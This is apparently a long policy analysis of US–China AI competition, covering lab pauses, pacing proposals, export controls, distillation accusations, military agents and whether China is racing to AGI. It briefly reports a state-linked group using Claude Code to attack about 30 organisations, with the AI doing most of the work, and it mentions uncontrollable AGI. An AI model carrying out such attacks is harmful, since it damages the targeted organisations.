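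Copying seems to matter most for coding agents. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but a coding agent edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer, where the customer can record each action. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese developer MiniMax had collected about 13 million exchanges with Claude in a campaign focused on agentic coding. Delaying the release of American agents could therefore slow Chinese agents more than it would slow other Chinese models.

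These estimates are rough. Parrack's ratio of 3.5 compares one laboratory with another, and the Institute for Progress's ratio of 16 is also for leading laboratories, so the two differ widely on a figure that both arguments depend on. The estimate of 6.5 months is also based on little evidence about how much distillation helps.

Gan's model of racing laboratories gives another reason why a slowdown may delay progress less than it appears to. Companies keep installing chips while they slow down, so they resume with more computing power. In the model, a laboratory that halves the share of its computing power devoted to research needs 22.1 months instead of 18 to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses every human expert. By the same equations, a complete stop of six months at the beginning would delay that AI by only about 2.4 months, while the same stop just before the end would delay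 it by the full six.

This assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not the company is releasing better models. If customers or investors left during the pause, the company could not buy as many chips, and the delay would be longer.

### From pauses to proposed rules

By early December Amodei had published a second essay, this time with principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. It also discusses OpenAI's wish to pace and Anthropic's voluntary steps.

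*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI company employees, had also called on governments to pace frontier development. Their appeal makes sense if no company can safely slow down alone, and Gan's model supports it. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, it doesn't slow the race because each laboratory still gains as much from going faster as before.

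Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress were more hesitant. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a reply to the letter, they say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would first define how much automation of AI research is dangerous. If companies passed that threshold, governments would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. Like Amodei, they want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time, but they doubt that a slowdown is needed yet.

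### Were the pauses a sign of weak pressure?

OpenAI stopped training soon after one of the most alarming Chinese releases on record. Chinese models may have put little pressure on its research, or the pressure may have been real but OpenAI could still take a short break. Two weeks is only 7% to 12% of a lead of four to seven months, so even a company seriously worried about China could have accepted the loss.

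The lead over China can't fully explain OpenAI's pause, because OpenAI had no comparable lead over Anthropic, its closest rival. If OpenAI had cared only about staying ahead, competition with Anthropic should have kept it from pausing. Anthropic's pause reduced the risk of falling behind, but Anthropic reported it on 31 August, after OpenAI had resumed. For a few weeks, the security failures seem to have outweighed competition from both Anthropic and China.

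The pauses are also poor evidence of what a company would do by choice. OpenAI paused because it had to deal with break-ins, while Amodei is asking companies to slow down before the next disaster. Chinese competition could also have shortened the pauses without preventing them, but OpenAI has published nothing that would let anyone check this.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat stronger evidence that the competitive pressure leaves room for delay, because OpenAI gave up a planned release and no fixed new date was reported. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and holding back an improved version hurts it less than falling behind would. A slowdown would be a harder test if it lasted longer than the Chinese lag or began after a Chinese model had caught up.

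## What the US government and military did

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Within hours, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The Republican Party had promised to repeal the order in its July 2024 platform, so R1 can't have been the reason. A week later, as technology shares fell, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke the order, because Biden had held American companies back without asking whether China would do the same.

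Sacks cited a foreign release to defend a decision that Trump's party had already promised to make. Most of the government's other decisions on AI concern general models or the chips that run them. The evidence on agents comes mainly from the armed forces.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025, three days after R1's release and four days before the fall in share prices, Trump ordered his advisers to produce an AI plan within 180 days. The White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July. It describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI and compares this with the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Its roughly 90 measures include faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies and stricter enforcement of chip controls.

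Trump would probably have pursued most of these without R1, since he had campaigned on producing more energy and cutting regulation. R1 may have had more influence on two smaller measures. The plan encourages American open-weight models, partly because they might become standards for businesses and researchers worldwide. It also calls for CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek that September, which it would have had little reason to do if few people had used DeepSeek's models.

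Arguments about competition with China did not always persuade Congress. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though the freeze's supporters said a patchwork of state rules would help China.

### An order postponed for twelve days

The clearest case of a president citing China to stop something is Trump backing off an executive order on testing AI models with hacking ability. Anthropic announced one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 and restricted access to it because of that ability. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that officials then spent weeks negotiating the order. It would have let developers choose to give national security agencies access to a model up to 90 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. OpenAI and Anthropic had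 indicated their support.

Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". He thought the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

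Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had called Trump that morning. He reportedly argued that voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American developers down and let China take the lead. He also feared that a later administration would make it mandatory. Earlier that week he had attended briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Kahn reports similar calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Both men run companies that develop advanced models, so they had a commercial reason to oppose a review regardless of what China was doing.

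There are other accounts of Trump's motives. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who fear AI will cause a catastrophe. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the second remark to Sacks. Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. These accounts are compatible, and a president who already disliked regulation would have found the argument about China easy to accept.

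Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June after all. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes its text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The main change Lennett identifies is a cut in the maximum review period from 90 days to 30. The order does not mention China, though it refers to American "global AI dominance". Like the draft, it rules out compulsory licensing. One section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully.

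Three weeks before the postponement, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind American models. A 90-day review would have taken up more than a third of that lead, and a 30-day review takes up about an eighth. But developers can continue research while officials test a finished model, so a review delays customers' access more than it delays the next model. Companies can also avoid the delay by declining to take part.

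The argument about China can therefore have changed at most the postponement and the shorter review, and it may not fully explain the shorter review. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a practical objection to a 90-day review, that CAISI might not have enough staff to review every model in the queue. Developers had recently released six models in three months. The White House hasn't explained why it chose 30 days.

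No Chinese release seems to have prompted the postponement. DeepSeek had previewed V4 four weeks earlier, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had not yet come out. Trump also spoke of keeping a lead rather than responding to a rival that had just caught up. The episode is good evidence that general concern about China can weaken a safety measure, but it provides little evidence that a particular foreign model did so.

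There was also pressure to sign the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favoured it, and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had called for compulsory tests. The White House had also blocked Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to Kahn. That summer the government briefly placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The administration was therefore willing to restrict the strongest American models when it considered them dangerous, even though it spoke of protecting the American lead.

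### Controls on chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can use to build frontier models. The main changes to the controls don't fit a pattern of tightening after strong Chinese models appeared, which would be expected if those models had driven the policy.

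| Date | Change | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on AI chips | Tighter | Before ChatGPT |
| January 2025 | More checks on chipmakers' customers; Z.ai put on a trade blacklist | Tighter | Four days before R1 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter | Three months after R1 |
| May 2025 | BIS stops plans for worldwide licensing | Looser | Four months after R1 |
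| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed to resume | Looser | Six months after R1 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China | Looser | Two months after Kimi K2 Thinking |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | Tighter | Four months after Kimi K3 |

When BIS tightened the rules in January 2025, it cited China's wish to surpass the American armed forces (Federal Register, 2025). That concern is long-standing and doesn't depend on any one AI model.

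The H20 restriction is the government action most likely to have been a response to R1. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits, and officials were discussing a ban within days of the fall in share prices. But Biden's officials had also considered a ban, and the government told Nvidia it was worried the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restriction lasted about three months.

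The loosening of chip export controls in 2026 is harder to explain as a simple response to competitive pressure. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials should refuse certain chip exports to China. Supporters of such sales also cite competition with China, arguing that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will stay dependent on them. Opponents say the chips will help China catch up. A strong Chinese model therefore doesn't determine which policy the government will choose.

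The November rule closes a gap in the earlier controls. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that such rentals could account for a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than a set amount of computing power, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, though companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt.

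BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting round existing restrictions. It came out after reports that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China through South-East Asia, and while Congress was expected to examine the administration's record. These events seem to explain the timing better than Kimi K3, which was already four months old. Chinese models may have added to the concern. A former OpenAI researcher claimed online that Moonshot, DeepSeek and others had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to import, but a single post is weak evidence for such a large claim.

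The government was also divided. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump was about to visit President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and he reportedly put off tougher limits, remarking that you don't want to "insult China just before you get there". Diplomacy appears to have limited the effort to hold China back.

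Even well-enforced export controls affect only part of the competition. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) points out that the controls mainly target the chips used to train frontier models. Chinese factories can use open-weight models with less computing power and collect industrial data as they do so. Z.ai's history also suggests that the controls have limits. BIS put the company on its trade blacklist in January 2025, and it released GLM-5.2 seventeen months later.

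### Accusations of distillation

The campaign against distillation is more plausibly a response to Chinese models. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of copying American models on an "industrial scale". According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said this let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek previewed V4 the next day, so V4 can't have prompted the accusation, but earlier Chinese models could have. OpenAI and Anthropic had been making similar complaints since the start of the year.

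Kratsios promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to punish those responsible. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* describes a cable in which the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In July, the month K3 came out, Kratsios accused Moonshot of trying to extract proprietary functions from Claude Fable.

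The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September from the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies accused: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had spread their requests across many providers to avoid detection and collected billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop reported that they also claimed distillation formed "the core" of the companies' strategy.

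That last claim is much stronger than the claim that Chinese developers have copied some outputs. If it is true, American officials have less reason to fear that these companies will overtake American ones. The agencies accepted that distillation is an ordinary technique when developers have permission. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes that copying could give rivals agentic capabilities without the full cost of developing them.

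The agencies recommended that American developers detect such campaigns, change how their models respond to them and share intelligence with one another. Companies already had a commercial reason to take these defensive measures.

Washington faced harder decisions after K3. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) listed three: how tightly to control access to American frontier models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get American AI adopted abroad. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on," said Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute. According to Singh, Chinese developers were still worried in November that Washington might ban their open models. K3 had caused more alarm in the press than any other release, and it had led to accusations and discussion but no rule aimed at it specifically.

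### Military agents and autonomous weapons

The US military has cited China as a reason for buying autonomous systems since well before R1. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. Hicks was responding to the size of China's armed forces rather than its progress in AI.

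Military work on software agents also began too early for Manus to have caused it. On 5 March 2025, the day before Manus appeared, the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a project by Scale AI and other companies to use agents to help officers plan operations and run war games. The first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, partly to develop agents for military work. These contracts came after R1 and Manus, but agents were already a natural purchase because the American companies were selling them.

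For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including about $9.4 billion for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. This was the first time it had given autonomous systems a separate budget line. Competition with China was not the only reason for the size of the request, because the war in Ukraine had shown how useful cheap drones were. Most of the money was for vehicles and weapons, which may use AI but are not software agents.

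Agents have a larger place in the AI strategy that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. Among its seven leading projects are:

- **Agent Network**, which develops agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes
- **Enterprise Agents**, which does the same for office work
- **Swarm Forge**, in which combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI

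Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned systems, which may not do what their users intend. He described military AI as a race but linked its pace to innovation by American companies. The strategy suggests that American military leaders feel pressure to move quickly, but it doesn't show that any Chinese agent added to that pressure.

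The Chinese armed forces are interested in the same uses. Reuters reported in October 2025, based on patents, research papers and procurement records, that they were seeking AI for drone swarms, target recognition and planning. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown an autonomous military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that a system built on DeepSeek could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Such records show what the military wants and what suppliers promise, but not what its units can do. The government doesn't say how much of its official 2025 defence budget of about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion) goes to AI.

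The best-documented Chinese operation using an AI agent relied on an American one, Claude Code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be Chinese state-sponsored had used it to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic did not identify the group as part of the military. The case gives American officials a reason to improve their defences, but releasing American agents faster would not have prevented the attack and might have given the attackers a better tool.

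### The voluntary accord

Since September 2026 the government has also taken steps that competitive pressure would seem to discourage. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. A few days later Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

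The accord came ten weeks after K3, so alarm about China did not stop the White House from asking for more oversight. But it asked for very little. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and on the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI. The summer's OpenAI and Anthropic agent break-ins explain the accord better than anything China did. Concern about China may help explain why the accord was voluntary, but Trump's general dislike of regulation would explain that equally well.

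### Talks with China

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The main difference between their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The agreement came less than three weeks after the American agencies accused Chinese companies of systematic copying.

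Bessent described the plans on 10 November, before the next meeting. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could reduce one danger of a race, that a government mistakes an accident involving agents for a deliberate attack. The exchanges would not reveal how fast either side was training its next model.

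Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after BIS released its new chip rule. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own. He called this one of the trip's main achievements. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is vaguer. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

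If Bessent's account is right, the agreement goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It could also conflict with parts of Hegseth's strategy, depending on what counts as a major action and how closely a person has to supervise an agent helping to carry out strikes. Neither government has published a definition or a way to check that the other is complying.

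Bessent distinguished the agreement from the competition, saying American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen Trump also opposed global rules he thought could constrain AI. The two governments have so far discussed how to use AI and what to do when it goes wrong, but have not limited how fast either can develop it. They may return to the subject in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

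## Who promotes the race argument, and whether China is racing

In May 2026 David Sacks warned Trump that reviewing models before release could let China take the lead. American technology companies had been using this argument for almost a decade. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which takes the story from the New Yorker, reports that one official came to see Altman's claim as a sales pitch. Neither OpenAI nor any Chinese company had yet released a GPT-style language model, so Altman was not reacting to a foreign release.

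If companies make the race argument regardless of what China has just released, their making it after R1 or Kimi K3 is weak evidence that those models changed anything. Almost all the evidence on who makes the argument is about AI in general or AGI rather than agents.

### Who has used the argument, and for what

The Transformer article draws on *When the Chips are Down*, a 2026 paper by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh with Liu, Snell and Hashim. The paper traces what technology companies and investors wanted from the government when they talked about a race with China. The article starts in 2017, when China's government announced its aim to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and continues into Trump's second term. Its examples come from newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and submissions to officials.

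| Speaker | Claim about China | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg (2018) | Restrictions would put American companies behind Chinese ones | Freedom to develop technology such as facial recognition |
| Palantir and Scale AI | China could win the contest in military AI | A larger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) | A California safety bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
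| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake the US if it built powerful AI first | Tighter controls on chip exports |
| Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser controls on chip exports |
| OpenAI (2025) | American AI must prevail over the Communist Party's | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta (2025) | Separate state laws would help China surge ahead | No patchwork of state AI laws |

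Anthropic's Amodei and Nvidia want opposite policies, each of which suits the company asking for it. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need them. Some of these people no doubt believe what they say about China, as the article acknowledges.

OpenAI relied on the argument most heavily in March 2025, when it sent the White House its suggestions for the AI Action Plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times and in support of every proposal, including fewer copyright restrictions on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes its warning about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". DeepSeek's R1 had come out seven weeks earlier and may explain some of the emphasis. But OpenAI already wanted more data centres. It had announced Stargate, a project to build them, the day after R1's release.

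Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post on 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration and R1's release. In it, he told the president that America must win "the AI War" and linked to a letter with a five-point plan. He had almost certainly prepared both the advertisement and the letter before R1 appeared.

The California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said he objected because it covered the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky, so the warnings about China may have had little influence on his decision. A year later, lobbyists used the same warnings to support the ten-year freeze on state AI laws that the Senate rejected. One said that a "fractured, state-by-state system"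 would slow the US in its race with China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*.

These two campaigns cast doubt on a claim by Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America. She told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. The claim fits military spending better. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale won large contracts in those years. But AI was also improving quickly, which gave the Pentagon another reason to buy more of it.

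Politicians of both parties talk about the race but want different things from it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with European-style rules. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called R1 a "Sputnik moment" in a speech asking for more bipartisan work on AI. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, thinks the race framing helps companies get both government patronage and lighter rules.

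By 2026 some groups were blaming China for domestic opposition to AI. In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), the head of the American Edge Project claims that Beijing is trying to talk Americans into "handcuffing ourselves". Experts told Capelouto that the idea that China was meaningfully driving opposition to data centres was far-fetched. Capelouto also cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to present China as a threat.

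Transformer's examples show who made the argument and what they asked for, but not what officials would have decided without it. The article also gives no count of how often the same companies lobbied for the same things without mentioning China, which would help show how much they depended on the argument.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Hashim, who edits Transformer, co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*.

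The article discloses the funding and criticises people the foundation supported, so it hardly reads as a defence of its funder. But a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk would presumably welcome its conclusion that fear of China is a poor reason to give up safety rules.

### When an interested speaker is right

A company that profits from a claim may still be telling the truth. Zuckerberg wanted to avoid regulation when he told the Senate in 2018 that American companies could fall behind in facial recognition, but Chinese developers were already among the most accurate in an American government test that year. He was right that the competition was strong, but that did not show that American rules would make it stronger.

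Claims by people with a stake in the race argument can be checked against independent evidence, and there is plenty of it on capability. CAISI, the British AI Security Institute and Epoch AI all put Chinese models months behind American ones, so lobbyists who say that China is close are right. The Chinese government's aims are much harder to check. Rendall and colleagues compare AI companies to past groups that had privileged information and a stake in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats. For example, the US Air Force exaggerated its estimates of Soviet missiles during the Cold War.

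The critics' sources can have interests too. Chinese officials benefit if Americans believe that China only wants better factories, because that belief weakens the case for chip controls.

### Would fewer rules make the United States safer?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that removing safety rules would improve national security. He doesn't dispute that AI matters to national security, but he argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows innovation substantially, and that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

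On whether a lead will last, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Still, American developers have kept their lead since 2023, though it has averaged only about seven months by Epoch AI's count. If AI remains an ordinary technology, a country probably can't do enough with seven months to justify permanently weaker safeguards, but a lead of that length could matter a great deal if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

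Abiri also argues that clear rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty for companies and investors. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found that such regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness. That finding supports the view that sensible rules do little harm to competitiveness, but it is weaker evidence that they make companies innovate faster. It is not evidence about the effects of a rule designed to slow AI research, as pacing would.

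His security argument is the most convincing. He expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, then to make biological weapons easier to build, and eventually to produce AGI that nobody can control. An enemy can use a poorly protected American model against the United States, much as suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code. But American rules can't stop anyone from downloading a Chinese open-weight model, so rules in one country address only part of the danger.

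### What China's government has planned

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, writing that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he found that almost all the talk of a race came from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts these companies' pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

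China's published plans mostly support him. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The strategy is about getting AI into industries, and its most urgent aims are to strengthen the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but only to say that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. In the state newspaper People's Daily, China's economic planning agency compared AI to steam engines, electricity and the internet. A country benefits from these technologies by using them widely, whether or not it had them first.

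Kyle Chan makes a similar case in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. He describes Chinese developers as competing in three areas:

- **Efficiency.** They get more from scarce chips. Moonshot, for example, trains models to work with numbers stored in only four bits, which reduces the memory they need.
- **Adoption.** They give models away and sell services around them. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.
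- **Physical products.** Chinese companies are putting AI into cars, robots and delivery vehicles.

The last of these includes agents. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant operates apps by itself to order food or book tickets. Huawei is working with app developers so that its phone agent can deal directly with their agents. When Chan wrote, Apple had released nothing truly agentic for the iPhone, and Google had only recently shown such features for Android. An American phone maker could therefore face pressure from China in consumer agents even if no one in Beijing cares about AGI. These phones have had trouble getting access to major apps such as WeChat, so the Chinese lead may be less useful than it sounds.

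The Chinese government's actions also cast doubt on the idea that it is racing to AGI. It has made no concerted effort to gather computing power into one national project, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chipmakers. It would probably have accepted the chips if it expected AGI within a couple of years and thought that coming second would be disastrous. The limits could be consistent with expecting a contest that lasts decades.

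By the same tests, the American government isn't clearly racing either. It has no national AGI project, and it let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. Rendall and colleagues cite those sales as a sign that American policy has not been consistent with a race.

All of this evidence is public, and a secret programme would not appear in a Five-Year Plan. But training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips, and China has too few to divert many to one without its companies noticing.

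### What Chinese developers want

Some of the companies' founders do want AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal, and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI in September 2025 as a step towards superintelligence. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) also says it is pursuing AGI, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 partly to pay for more research on its models. Chan names Liang and Wu as exceptions, but they run two of China's most important developers.

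They spend far less than American companies. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by the spring of 2026, including from its share listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced a total of $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Chan, and Tom's Hardware later reported plans of about $725 billion.

Zhipu is a start-up, so Alibaba is a fairer comparison with the large American companies. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is roughly $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the average for the four American companies, according to Chan's figures. Wu has since said that Alibaba will spend more.

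Low spending doesn't show that these companies lack ambition. Liang blamed the chip ban, and Chan agrees that export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American ones in computing power. A developer that wants AGI but can't get the chips will work on efficiency, just like one that never wanted AGI, though the two would behave differently if the controls ended.

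Some Chinese developers doubt that they can win. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, Bloomberg reported. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap might be widening. Patent-race theory predicts that a follower with so little chance of overtaking the leader will aim for something other than first place. Both men spoke six months before the release of Kimi K3, which may have changed some minds.

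Chinese scientists also disagree more than American developers do about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a government-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao both think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. People who believe this would count work on robots as work on AGI. Chan's division between a Chinese race in robotics and an American race to AGI may therefore be too neat.

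The claim that the race is a fiction fits the Chinese government's published aims better than it fits DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It has little bearing on commercial pressure, because an American company can lose customers to Moonshot whether Moonshot wants to build superintelligence or a profitable coding tool. Chan himself told Congress that Washington should not dismiss Beijing's technological ambitions, and he recommended export controls, help for data centres and support for open-source models.

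### The case for racing

*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known argument that the race is worth winning. Aschenbrenner expected AI to automate AI research and suddenly make progress much faster. He argued that a country a few months ahead then could soon have weapons its rivals could not resist. If that country was China, he wrote, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He wanted a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy.

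Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to make superintelligence safe, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Amodei made much the same argument for pacing two years later. Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that buys shares mainly in energy, chip and data-centre companies.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended that Congress fund a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission published this recommendation a day before DeepSeek previewed R1, so R1 can't have prompted it.

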